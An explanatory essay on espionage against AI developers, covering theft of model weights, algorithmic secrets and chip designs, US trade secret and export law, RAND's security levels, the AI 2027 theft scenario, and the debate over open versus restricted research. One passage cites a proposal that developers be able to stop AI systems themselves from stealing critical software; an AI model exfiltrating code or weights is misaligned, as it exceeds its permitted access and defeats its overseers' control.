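# Espionage against AI technology and the case for controlling access to AI research

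## What can be taken from AI developers, and how

In espionage against AI technology, governments, companies or individuals take AI know-how that its developers want to keep to themselves. It is a branch of industrial espionage, and many of its methods, such as bribing an employee, planting a job applicant or buying into a firm, are far older than AI. It differs from other industrial espionage in how many uses the technology has. The same technology can write software, help design chips, sort surveillance footage, steer weapons and find weaknesses in a network's defences. In a joint address with the head of the FBI in 2022, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, told businesses that anyone working on AI or other advanced research probably held know-how of interest to the Chinese Communist Party.

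Developers and governments can respond to that interest by guarding particular files and prosecuting thieves. Some people would go further and limit who may do AI research, what researchers may publish, or who may use the results. If AI has many uses besides hacking, does the risk of theft justify such limits? The answer depends largely on what can be taken, because some assets are useful immediately and others are nearly worthless to someone who lacks chips and engineers.

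### What a taker might want

A trained model consists of numbers called weights. RAND (2024), a US research institute, found that a thief with the weights file would need only computing power and the model's architecture to run the model. RAND put the computing cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of a word). The thief might work out the architecture, which is the model's structure before training, from the weights. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief would avoid that expense and the developer's monitoring and usage limits, but the weights alone would not enable the thief to build the next model.

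RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked and could not be recalled, citing press reports on a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science written for governments, lists no confirmed and publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. The two statements are consistent only if a leak does not count as a theft. Both also rely on public information, and a competent intelligence service would try to keep any theft secret.

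Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for building or training models, including lessons about what failed. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) sorts these methods by stage. Some apply before or during training, such as new architectures or ways of cleaning data. Others improve a model after its main training, for example by using people's ratings of its answers. The rest make a finished model run faster or answer better. Much of the value of algorithmic secrets lies in the computing power they save. Between 2012 and 2023, the computation a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. At that average rate, a developer using year-old methods needs nearly three times as much computation for the same result.

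Someone who steals a method still needs chips, data and engineers able to apply it before they have anything to run, and without these they may do better to sell it. But a good method can improve every later model, which is why Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider some algorithmic secrets more valuable, in some respects, than any single model. These secrets are also harder to guard than model weights. A frontier model's weights fill terabytes, so a developer has some chance of noticing the transfer, while some of the most important ideas can be explained in a few sentences of conversation. A secret can stay valuable for anywhere from weeks to years, depending on how soon somebody else discovers it independently.

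Training data is a relatively weak target for theft. Developers often scrape it from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, as RAND noted, so a rival with money can lawfully assemble much of the same material. Knowledge of which data to discard is harder to get, and is better classed with the algorithmic secrets. Stolen data is also useless without the computing power to train on it.

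Stolen chip and data centre designs are useful to someone who wants to build their own computing power. Former Google engineer Linwei Ding took chip blueprints, some of which Google hoped would give it an edge over Amazon and Microsoft and reduce its reliance on Nvidia, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He also took information about the software platform that lets Google's data centres train large models. Using a chip blueprint still requires a factory that can make the chip, and using a data centre design requires a supply of chips.

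Any customer can obtain a model's outputs. Training another model on those outputs, called distillation, can transfer some of the stronger model's abilities. The taker needs its own model to train, chips to train it on, and a large number of the stronger model's outputs.

AI developers can also lose skilled staff, who carry tacit knowledge, the know-how that documents leave out, such as a sense of which experiments are worth running. A new employer still has to supply chips and colleagues. Hiring these people is ordinarily lawful. Under the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, a judge in a federal trade secret suit may not bar someone from taking a new job, even if the judge sees a threat to a secret. The judge may set conditions on the job, but only on evidence of threatened misuse, not merely because of what the person knows.

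### The routes

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 techniques in nine categories, from attacks on out-of-date software to an armed break-in. The twenty specialists who advised them worried most about techniques that target people: bribery, extortion, planting someone as an employee, or getting an employee to talk. They also judged several techniques, including the use of exposed passwords, feasible even for amateurs, because these depend more on the target's carelessness than on the attacker's skill. These are a small panel's judgments of what could work, and they don't measure how often each technique has been used.

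Insiders have authorised access, so they don't need to break in. In a civil case outside AI, *Comet Technologies USA, Inc. v. XP Power, LLC* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, described how former staff of Comet, a maker of X-ray and radio-frequency equipment, used thousands of the company's confidential documents at a competitor. They delivered complete designs and a development plan for new product lines in just nine days.

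An outsider can reach the same files by breaking into the network. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model against the most capable attackers, and that the missing defences might take about five years to develop. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions a breach of Microsoft's email systems as one of several reported at leading AI companies.

Research funding works differently because the researcher hands over the results willingly. On 30 September 2026 MI5 issued an alert saying that the China General Technology Research Institute was funding academic work on subjects including AI on behalf of China's Ministry of State Security (MSS), the country's main civilian intelligence service. More than 100 UK-based academics had contributed to projects the institute funded, according to AsiaOne's *UK accuses China of using academics to spy on AI* (2026).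 China dismissed the allegation as *‘Imaginary and purely fabricated’*, the phrase Stan (2026) uses as a headline.

Spies can gain access to a company's technology by recruiting people who know about it or by investing in the company. According to City AM's *MI5 boss warns British businesses over Chinese spying risk*, MI5's head, Ken McCallum, said in 2023 that suspected Chinese agents had approached more than 20,000 people in Britain, some of them through LinkedIn. He also said that more than 20 Chinese firms had considered or attempted investments to gain access to sensitive technology. The figures do not show how many of these efforts succeeded.

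Bulk querying means signing up for access to a model, often through many accounts, and collecting its answers. It requires no contact with the developer's staff or internal systems.

A rule about who may join a laboratory affects insiders and recruits, and perhaps funded academics. It does little to stop intrusion and nothing to stop bulk querying, so anyone arguing for such a rule should explain which route it would close.

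### Who does the taking

Security specialists usually rank attackers by resources. The scale that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use starts with one person who has $1,000 and a few days. Crime syndicates and insiders are in the middle, and a state operation with 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion is at the top. For courts and policymakers, who the attacker works for matters at least as much as the attacker's resources.

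State services such as the MSS can combine several routes and wait years for a result. Specialists treat them as the most serious threat. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 people from industry, government and civil society what mattered most, and deterring states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets came first. Several of the paper's authors disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security services, though the ranking came from the people they consulted.

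Some companies act for a state. In August 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and agencies from twelve other countries named three Chinese technology firms in *UK allies expose China tech companies enabling cyber campaign* (NCSC, 2025). Other companies act for themselves, and a foreign headquarters does not show which kind a company is. In November 2026, a New York jury convicted Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, of conspiring to steal trade secrets as it grew and of defrauding banks. The jury acquitted it of racketeering, the charge prosecutors had used to try to present the whole business as a criminal enterprise. Huawei blames a few employees and will appeal (Sisak and Neumeister, 2026, *Chinese tech giant Huawei is guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets*).

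Individuals sometimes steal first and look for a buyer later. An American named Lange, disgruntled with his former employer, offered its manufacturing processes to third parties. The company told the FBI, and Lange got 30 months in prison. Such a person may not know at the time of the theft whether the buyer will be a competitor, a start-up or a foreign government, though the buyer's identity matters a great deal under US law.

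### Theft, contract and lawful learning

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 made stealing trade secrets a federal crime. The Act defines a trade secret as almost any kind of information that its owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret and that has economic value because others do not know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means. This definition is broad enough to cover a weights file or an unpublished training method. The U.S. Code sets out the Act's two offences in *Economic espionage* and the section after it.

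| | Section 1831, economic espionage | Section 1832, theft of trade secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Who benefits | A foreign government, or an organisation or agent acting for one | Anyone other than the owner |
| Kind of benefit | Any | Economic |
| Harm to the owner | No proof needed | The thief intends it or knows it will follow |
| Link to trade | No proof needed | The secret relates to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce |
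| Maximum for a person | 15 years and $5 million | 10 years and $250,000 |
| Maximum for an organisation | $10 million or three times the secret's value, whichever is greater | $5 million or three times the secret's value, whichever is greater |

On paper, section 1831 is the simpler charge. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2014), section 1832 requires the thief to know that the theft will injure the owner and benefit someone else, while section 1831 does not require knowledge of injury. Under the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *23.14 Economic Espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831)*, which quotes earlier cases, "any manner of benefit" to the foreign state is enough. The Ninth Circuit's *23.15 Theft of Trade Secrets (18 U.S.C. § 1832)* requires an economic benefit.

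It is difficult to prove that a thief intended to benefit a foreign government or knew that the theft would. A private company abroad does not count as an arm of the state unless the state substantially owns, controls, sponsors or dominates it. A thief who meant to enrich only himself, or a company without such state involvement, is therefore guilty under section 1832 alone. This is why a judge in August 2026 could throw out Ding's seven convictions for economic espionage and leave his seven for theft in place. Both sections also cover attempts and conspiracies, for which prosecutors need to prove only that the defendant reasonably believed the information was a trade secret.

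Much of what companies resent is not theft. The statute's list of "improper means" includes bribery, misrepresentation, electronic espionage and breaking a duty of secrecy, and it expressly excludes reverse engineering and independent discovery. It is lawful to read a rival's papers, take its product apart or download an open-weight model (one whose weights are public), though a licence may restrict how the material is used. Breach of contract falls between theft and lawful learning. An employee who breaks a confidentiality agreement may also be stealing a trade secret, but a customer who breaks a website's terms of use has breached a private agreement, and the owner's usual remedy is to close the account or sue.

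Courts can find the boundary hard to apply. In the Comet case, the trial judge misinformed the jury about which side had to prove whether outsiders could readily have discovered the secrets by proper means. The Ninth Circuit therefore ordered a new trial, with one judge dissenting, and Comet lost its damages and a permanent injunction, according to the National Law Review's *A $40 Million Jury Instruction Error Sends Trade Secret Dispute Back* (2026).

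### Export rules and fundamental research

Trade secret law punishes theft, while export law restricts what the holder of a technology may share, even with a trusted colleague. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs these export controls. Its *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as a "deemed export" to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. An engineer may therefore need a licence before explaining a controlled chip-making process to a visiting researcher. The rule does not cover object code, the compiled form of a program that a machine runs. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports*, it also does not cover releases to US citizens, permanent residents or certain protected people such as refugees, so an engineer could share the same information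 with a Chinese citizen who has a green card without making a deemed export.

Universities can mostly work alongside foreign colleagues without licences because fundamental research is exempt. BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* defines this as research in science, engineering and mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely, and on which they have accepted no restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. Researchers can delay publication briefly to protect a patent without losing the exemption, but controlled technology brought in from outside the project stays controlled. BIS holds that a collaboration confined to fundamental research is exempt even if a partner is on the Entity List, the US register of foreign organisations subject to special licensing requirements.

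The exemption for fundamental research depends on the intention to publish. A training method that a university group intends to publish is not subject to the export rules, but the same method held by a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable models of its time) becomes subject to them once the company decides to keep it secret. Whether a foreign employee then needs a licence to see it depends on the kind of technology and the employee's country. The definition of fundamental research does not depend on how useful the result would be to a foreign army or intelligence service, so people who want to restrict open AI research on those grounds would have to rewrite the exemption or find a way round it.

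## The case for restricting access to AI research

People who want to narrow access to AI research argue mainly from what they expect the technology to do, and less from what thieves have already taken. Their argument has five steps:

1. Advanced AI will give its holders broad military and economic power.
2. Its most valuable parts are files and ideas, and a thief can copy both.
3. Capable states are trying to get them.
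4. AI developers cannot stop those states alone.
5. Strong security takes years to build, so developers and governments must narrow access before the most powerful systems exist.

Someone could accept the first four steps and still reject the last, which also depends on the assumptions that narrower access would keep spies out and that slowing honest researchers would do less harm than the theft that the restrictions prevent.

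### How the argument developed

The early debate was about misuse of openly published research. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage et al., 2018) suggested that researchers assess the risks of work in sensitive areas before publishing it, and that developers offer some systems only through controlled access.

By 2024 the leading developers had largely stopped publishing their best methods, and attention shifted to what they kept private. RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government for its study of how to protect model weights. It focused on weights partly because a developer can keep them on a few secured servers, whereas many engineers need to know a model's architecture. RAND graded defences by the attackers they could stop, but did not specify which models need which grade.

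Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, framed the subject as a matter of national survival the same year. In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that "superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people, "will be utterly decisive in international military competition". He predicted that American developers would leak the key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in mid-2026. It is impossible to tell from public sources whether he was right, because a leaked idea may leave no trace.

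AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, depicts China stealing an American AI model. A company called OpenBrain builds Agent-2, a model that triples the speed of the company's research. Only a small group at OpenBrain and a few dozen officials are supposed to know what the model can do, but Chinese spies have been inside the company for years. The Chinese government has been weighing whether to steal the previous model or wait for a better one, since it may get only one chance. In February 2027 it steals Agent-2 using an insider's access. A monitoring system detects the transfer too late to stop it.

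The White House then adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team and orders cyberattacks on the Chinese project. The attacks do little damage because China has already disconnected its main data centre from outside networks. Both countries reposition military forces around Taiwan.

The story shows why supporters want restrictions early. In it, thieves are already inside OpenBrain by the time everyone can see the model's value. The story is not evidence that such a theft will happen, and AI 2027 describes its forecasts beyond 2026 as much less grounded than its earlier ones. Secrecy also fails to prevent the theft in the story, even though OpenBrain had already confined knowledge of Agent-2 to a small circle.

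### Why a theft could matter more in future

Aschenbrenner conceded in 2024 that stealing GPT-4 would do little for China. Stealing a model that can do AI research would be different, because the thief could have many copies of it work on building its successors. The number of copies would be limited mainly by the thief's supply of chips.

This scenario worried Aschenbrenner most. A country far behind could catch up almost at once, and the leader would lose the time it needed to make its systems safe. He thought a lead of one or two years left a reasonable margin for safety work, but a lead of one or two months left none. He therefore presented secrecy as a safety measure as well as a military one.

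More recent proposals also focus on automated research. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is chiefly for a developer close to fully automating its own AI research. At that stage, according to the standard, frontier models are more valuable for internal research than for serving paying customers. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) says that if rapid autonomous improvement to catastrophic capabilities becomes possible, developers should be able to stop both people and AI systems from stealing critical software. The case for restrictions is much stronger for someone who expects automated research soon than for someone who thinks it is decades away.

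Aschenbrenner considered protecting algorithmic secrets even more urgent than protecting model weights, because developers were already inventing the methods that later systems would use. He estimated that, with efficiency improving roughly threefold a year, a two-year lead in methods is worth about a tenfold increase in computing power, and a four-year lead about a hundredfold increase. By comparison, he guessed that US export controls on chips raised Chinese developers' computing costs only about threefold.

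The larger figures hold only if Chinese researchers would take years to find the same methods themselves. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models competed with leading American ones on several benchmarks after training with about a tenth of the computing power. This supports the claim that good methods can make up for scarce chips. But DeepSeek had also paid for its own research into methods, so the example shows that a secret can lose its value because rivals discover it independently.

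### Keeping a state out

The third step is the hardest for outsiders to check. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted said that states were actively targeting American AI, and the US intelligence agencies' 2024 threat assessment named AI as a priority for foreign services. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to AI 2027, reports an anonymous poll of security professionals who broadly agreed that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030. The poll measures expectations, and people who attend AI security workshops may be more worried than most. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the most serious state attacks they knew of had never become public. If so, a short list of public cases offers little reassurance, but the secrecy also makes the claim hard to disprove.

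The fourth step depends on how good the defences are. Each of RAND's five security levels (SL1 to SL5) matches a standard of defence to a type of attacker and includes the measures from the levels below it. The resources in this table come from Dean's summary of RAND's definitions.

| Level | Attacker the defence should stop | Attacker's resources | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 and several days | Multifactor login, access logs |
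| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Up to $10,000 and several weeks | Weights kept on servers only, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, corporate spies and insiders | Up to $1 million, several months and about ten professionals | Software that lets staff use weights without copying them, an insider-threat programme |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state services | Up to $10 million, a year and about 100 people | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, vetting of investors |
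| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Up to $1 billion, several years and about 1,000 people | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

The biggest change comes between SL3 and SL4, where a developer can no longer trust software or general-purpose hardware at critical points. One example of this change is a hardware limit on outgoing data. A model's answers are tiny compared with its weights, so the limit can let answers through while making the weights very slow to copy. Some of RAND's experts thought this measure highly effective and nearly free of side effects, while others thought it would fail and badly hurt legitimate use.

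They disagreed even more about what would stop a state. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others said no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The case for restrictions needs the truth to lie between these views. If the first group is right, developers can protect themselves and the fourth step fails, and if the second is right, narrowing access to the weights would give little protection against the attackers who matter most.

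Developers do not publicly state which security level they have reached, according to a speaker in *Security*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, so the public has only outsiders' estimates. Dean thought in 2025 that start-ups such as OpenAI and Anthropic were at SL2 for their weights and that Google might be at SL3. He expected American developers to have reason to move to SL3 in 2026. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies broadly at SL3, which would leave them vulnerable to attack by a determined state.

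The companies' written policies support the same conclusion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard, which is meant to protect against criminals, corporate spies and employees, but against state programmes only if they use broad, untargeted techniques. Anthropic expected to need a higher standard that could stop states from stealing model weights, especially if AI dramatically accelerated progress. A critical review, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, describes Anthropic as the only company that said it wanted to protect against states, and expresses doubt that it would be ready in time. Google DeepMind's plans went no higher than SL4, and OpenAI had not yet written its standard.

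Aschenbrenner argues that developers will not close the gap alone, partly because they lack the ability. He cites an unnamed security expert who thought that even after a private crash programme to improve security, China could probably still steal the weights of a very advanced model if it made the theft its top priority. The expert thought only something close to a government project would bring the chance below 10%. That is one person's guess, though RAND also thought SL5 would probably require help from national security agencies.

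The other reason is competition. If strict security slows a company's research by 10%, the company may fall behind a less careful rival, even though the country would be better off if every company accepted the delay. Aschenbrenner argues that research at 90% of the pace, kept as a national lead, is better than research at full pace that all leaks. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo accepts that companies have strong incentives to protect their intellectual property but argues that market forces will not be enough. The competition argument supports common rules for all developers, but it does not show that 10% is the right estimate of the slowdown or that everything would leak without strict security.

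### A stolen model without its safeguards

A second argument for tight security is that a thief who runs a model's weights elsewhere escapes the developer's filters, monitoring and account bans. This argument applies whether or not countries are in a race.

Theft of a model matters more as developers come to rely on its safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. If a model is acceptable only because of its safeguards, it is no longer acceptable once a government or terrorist group has stolen it and can remove them.

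The argument supports securing the weights of dangerous models, except where the weights of similarly capable models are already public. It has little bearing on who may study AI, though it may extend to a few methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that some techniques for improving a finished model are cheap enough for small groups to use on openly available models.

### What supporters ask for

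**Vetting and clearances.** Aschenbrenner wants security clearances, regular integrity tests, constant monitoring and less freedom for staff to leave. Gekker and colleagues propose milder, government-supported background checks for people with access to sensitive systems. Their experts ranked this measure tenth for cost-effectiveness but did not place it among the ten most important priorities. Vetting makes sense if states work through insiders and if developers cannot investigate their own staff well enough, since a government can consult records that an employer cannot.

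If one person can copy what matters, **fewer people should have access**. Dean assumes that about 0.5% of employees with broad access to secrets leak them to a rival state, as spies or under coercion. He considers this rate roughly consistent with the Manhattan Project. At that rate, if each person's risk is independent, a group of 1,000 almost certainly contains at least one leaker. The chance is about 63% for a group of 200 and 14% for a group of 30. Cutting access from 1,000 people to 200 therefore reduces the expected number of leakers, but having at least one is still more likely than not.

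Aschenbrenner thinks only dozens of people need the key details of any one breakthrough. RAND's experts disagreed about whether a developer should limit access to model weights to a few dozen people or fewer. Some said weights could not be secure otherwise, and others called this limit unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. Software that lets researchers use weights without copying them would make it easier to protect weights without keeping researchers from using them, but there is no equivalent for an idea that a researcher has to understand.

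Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartmentalization the central principle for protecting algorithmic secrets. Each person learns only what their job requires, so few people or computers hold a complete method. The case for this depends on the claim that the ideas themselves are worth stealing. Milder forms resemble ordinary company practice, but defending ideas against capable states could mean isolated offices and limits on remote work, travel and communication. The researchers expect this to disrupt daily work more than protecting weights would, because ideas pass through so many conversations and documents.

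**Isolated computing.** Aschenbrenner asks for data centres with no outside network connection and military-grade guards, both for training models and for running them. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* offers a design for running models with one-way data links, which builders could start on now with proven technology. Its limited connections and fixed software make it better suited to national security work, emergency response and pilot projects than to general use. Isolation protects against the theft of files through a network or a building, but not against employees sharing what they remember.

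**Government threat intelligence.** Sharing information about threats and incidents ranked second in importance among the priorities Gekker and colleagues collected. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) want a centre where frontier developers and security agencies can exchange warnings, and they want intelligence staff to carry out practice attacks on developers' systems. Their main worry is secret tampering with models, but many of the same defences apply to theft. The case for these measures assumes that states are attacking and that developers cannot detect enough of the attacks alone. The measures do not require anyone to lose access to research.

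US policy already accepts much of the argument. A National Security Memorandum of October 2024 made it official policy to protect American AI from foreign intelligence services, and the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 warned against rivals free-riding on American innovation. But according to Gekker and colleagues, the government had not said how it would respond to a theft, and no office was in charge of deciding. They propose a largely classified plan for proportionate responses, such as sanctions, along with a vaguer public warning. Deterrence works only if states care about the threatened penalty and the US can identify the thief. A separate RAND study of how to make developers comply with security standards draws on the nuclear, chemical and health care industries, where regulators set requirements, then check and enforce compliance.

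**Limits on publication** depend most heavily on the claim that ideas confer lasting power, and they have less support than the other measures. Neither of the top-ten lists that Gekker and colleagues compiled includes any such limit, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which methods developers should share.

Aschenbrenner argues for restricting access with an example from the history of physics. In 1940 Enrico Fermi found that graphite could slow neutrons well enough to be useful in building a bomb. Leo Szilard, a fellow physicist, pressed him to keep the result secret, and Fermi reluctantly agreed. Early the next year the German physicist Walther Bothe measured graphite incorrectly and judged it unsuitable. The German project turned to heavy water, a choice that Aschenbrenner believes doomed it. Secrecy helped because Bothe made a mistake and had no published result to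 check it against. If he had measured correctly, Fermi's silence would have gained the Allies only a few months.

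## The case for open research, and the case for guarding only a few assets

Fermi's silence helped because Bothe couldn't check his mistaken result against Fermi's. Secrecy can also keep a country's own researchers from catching their mistakes. This is one reason some scientists and universities see openness as a country's main advantage, worth keeping even though rivals read the same papers. Others would leave basic research and hiring open but guard model weights, unreleased methods and advanced chips. Both groups oppose broad restrictions, but they disagree about whether a company should let anyone download its best model.

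### The Corson report

The classic statement of the openness view is the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), usually called the Corson report after the panel's chairman, Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. At the time, American officials feared that the Soviet Union was using American science to build up its forces. In March 1982 a speaker told former intelligence officers that Soviet spies exploited the country's "soft underbelly", which in his view included open access to knowledge and academics' wish to avoid government regulation.

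The FBI, the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency gave the National Academies panel secret briefings, and six members received more extensive ones. Intelligence officials estimated that about 70% of the militarily significant technology the Soviet Union had acquired came through its own and its allies' intelligence organisations. Most of the rest came from legal purchases, publications and other Soviet bodies. Scientists and students accounted for only "a small percentage", and the panel saw no documented case in which open scientific communication had directly caused a loss critical to national security.

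Panel members did not treat this as proof that universities were safe. They divided the process into four steps: a rival tries to obtain information, gets it, absorbs it into its own technology and becomes militarily stronger as a result. The evidence was fairly extensive for the first step but fragmentary for the last. The six members who had received the fuller briefings warned that bigger losses could still come, even though few were known so far. Intelligence officials expected Soviet collectors to turn to universities as other channels closed.

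The panel worried less about papers than about know-how. When a research project develops a manufacturing process, the valuable part is the "recipe", the series of practical steps that turns a scientific principle into a product. Visitors learn this tacit knowledge by working beside a research team for a long time, so the panel was concerned about foreign scientists who joined high-technology projects.

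The panel weighed the Soviet gains against the harm secrecy would do at home. Researchers would miss each other's results and take longer to find errors. The best scientists and students might avoid the controlled fields, which would be those most important to the armed forces. The panel therefore preferred "security by accomplishment" to security by secrecy. Its main example was the free spread of information about transistors in the early 1950s, which it credited with the later American lead in electronics and computers.

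The publication of wartime radar research is a more awkward example for the openness view. According to the National Academies, it enormously benefited universities and industry in the United States and also abroad, including in the Soviet Union. The openness view can hold even when rivals gain, as long as the open country gains more. But neither example shows how the same country would have done under secrecy.

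The panel also thought secrecy weakened the Soviet Union. Soviet scientists might understand a new American result, but military research there was so compartmentalized that the result might never reach a weapons designer. People who want to compartmentalize AI companies have to explain why this wouldn't also keep results from the companies' engineers.

### Directive 189

In September 1985 the Reagan administration turned much of this into policy. The White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), better known as National Security Decision Directive 189, directed that the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Agencies had to decide before awarding a grant whether national security required control, and if it did, they were to classify the work. They could not impose weaker restrictions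 on unclassified projects. This was more permissive than the Corson report, which had accepted a small "gray area" between free and classified research.

The promise had an exception for restrictions "provided in applicable U.S. Statutes", which left room for Congress and for export law. The directive relieved academics, but *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argued that a careful reading revealed a loophole. The promise also covered only federally funded fundamental research. Proprietary research fell outside the definition, so the directive does not protect what a frontier developer does in-house with its own money.

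The Pentagon reaffirmed the policy in 2008 and again in a memo that the Federation of American Scientists described as nearly identical. People with security backgrounds also criticized broader controls. A later academy panel led by Lew Allen, a former director of the National Security Agency, found that US export controls "fail to promote both military security and economic vitality", according to *NAS Panel Calls for Reform of U.S. Export Controls*.

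### The openness argument in 2026

The modern argument for open research starts from how quickly rivals find the same ideas. If a rival will find an idea within months anyway, keeping it secret delays the rival only by those months, and it also slows the country's own researchers. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites an internal Google memo, leaked in 2023, whose author saw "no moat" around AI developers, meaning nothing fundamental to stop one from overtaking another. The memo was one person's opinion, though, and the useful life of algorithmic secrets varies too widely for "months" to be right for all of them.

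Rivals also have their own strong researchers. American companies such as Meta pioneered open-weight models, but Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba now lead in releasing them. In July 2026 British and American government testers compared Moonshot's Kimi K3 with leading closed American models on hacking tasks. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the leading American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, and the strongest closed models did so six or seven times in ten. Woodward and Rogoyski consider the gap real but narrowing.

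These results show that a ban on American publication would leave foreign researchers with plenty to build on. They do not show how much Moonshot learned from American papers or models, or whether openness is safer when a rival is capable. The Corson panel was reassured partly by the Soviet military's poor record of absorbing new science. A country whose engineers can train a model like Kimi K3 needs American ideas less, but it can also use them much faster.

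Universities mainly defend international collaboration between researchers. In July, the Association of American Universities (AAU, 2026), which represents 69 research universities, objected to a proposed rule on federal grants. It told the White House budget office that discouraging international collaboration would damage American research leadership and national security. *OMB Proposes Broad Restrictions on International Research* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the rule would bar grant recipients from spending award money on collaboration with a wide range of countries, unless the law or a political appointee allowed it.

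Stand Up for Science, a campaign group, argued that the rule, which was meant to limit foreign partnerships, could force American scientists out of a large international project because of one Chinese member. The other partners would be unlikely to leave with them, so the Americans would lose access to the results. The group also argued that grant-funded work would lose its exemption from export controls as fundamental research. That exemption depends on researchers accepting no national security restrictions, and without it, ordinary conversations in a laboratory could require licences.

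By December 2026, the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American university research, had dropped some of its most controversial proposals for restricting international collaboration. *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that research organisations still thought the remaining limits could discourage partnerships that benefit the United States.

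The universities are more confident that restrictions drive researchers away than the evidence warrants. The AAU cites a leading HIV researcher who returned to China after more than two decades of training in the United States. But the researcher left because China offered better resources, and the AAU uses the case to illustrate unstable funding. The case shows that a country can lose a valuable researcher to a rival, but not that security rules cause such losses.

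Critics of openness also cite figures. The House Select Committee on China's *New Pentagon Research Security Initiatives Announced Following Select Committee Investigations* counts about 1,400 research papers from June 2023 to June 2025 that involved Chinese organisations. More than 700 of the papers had partners linked to China's defence research and industry. In Corson's terms, these collaborations are contacts through which know-how could pass. The figures do not show what the Chinese side learned beyond the published text, or whether it used that knowledge to build anything. A Pentagon official ordered a damage assessment of selected cases only after the committee published its findings.

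Supporters of open-weight models also point out that nobody can switch off a model its users have already downloaded. This argument appeals most to countries other than the United States and China. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required a licence before Anthropic could provide its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everyone, and allied governments and businesses lost access without warning. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend open-weight models as one hedge among several, although they describe this hedge as more politically exposed than people assume.

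Publishing a model's weights removes the need to steal them, because anyone can download them, including a spy's employer. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the model can do once someone removes its safeguards. American policy on open weights was unsettled in 2026. The Next Web's *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list* notes that the government's August technology strategy did not mention them, and expects a later AI plan to settle the matter.

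### Choosing what to guard

The narrower position accepts most of the case for open research and rejects open weights for the most capable models. Its reasoning also goes back to Corson. The National Academies panel recommended leaving university research entirely unrestricted unless it involved a technology that met all four of these conditions:

1. The technology is advancing quickly, and basic findings soon reach practical use.
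2. It has a clear military use, or it has both civilian and military uses and the research concerns how to produce it.
3. Acquiring it would soon give the Soviet Union a significant military advantage.
4. The United States is the only source, or the other sources are friendly countries that guard it equally well.

If research met all four conditions but did not merit classification, the panel would accept two mild restrictions. The government could keep citizens of named countries off the projects it funded, but it could not bar them from classrooms or buildings. It would also have 60 days to request changes to a manuscript, but the university would make the final decision.

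The panel wanted short lists as well as strict conditions. It asked for drastic cuts to the government's list of militarily critical technologies, which ran to about 700 pages. Technology executives told the panel they wanted the government to say exactly what it was controlling and why, and to lift a control promptly once other countries had caught up.

Applied to AI, the same reasoning leads to three questions about each asset: how much a rival would gain from it, how hard it would be for the rival to find or build independently, and what burdens guarding it would impose, including slower research. The first question covers Corson's first three conditions, and the second covers the fourth. The third comes from the panel's wider weighing of such burdens, which also considered that most universities have no means of monitoring who learns what.

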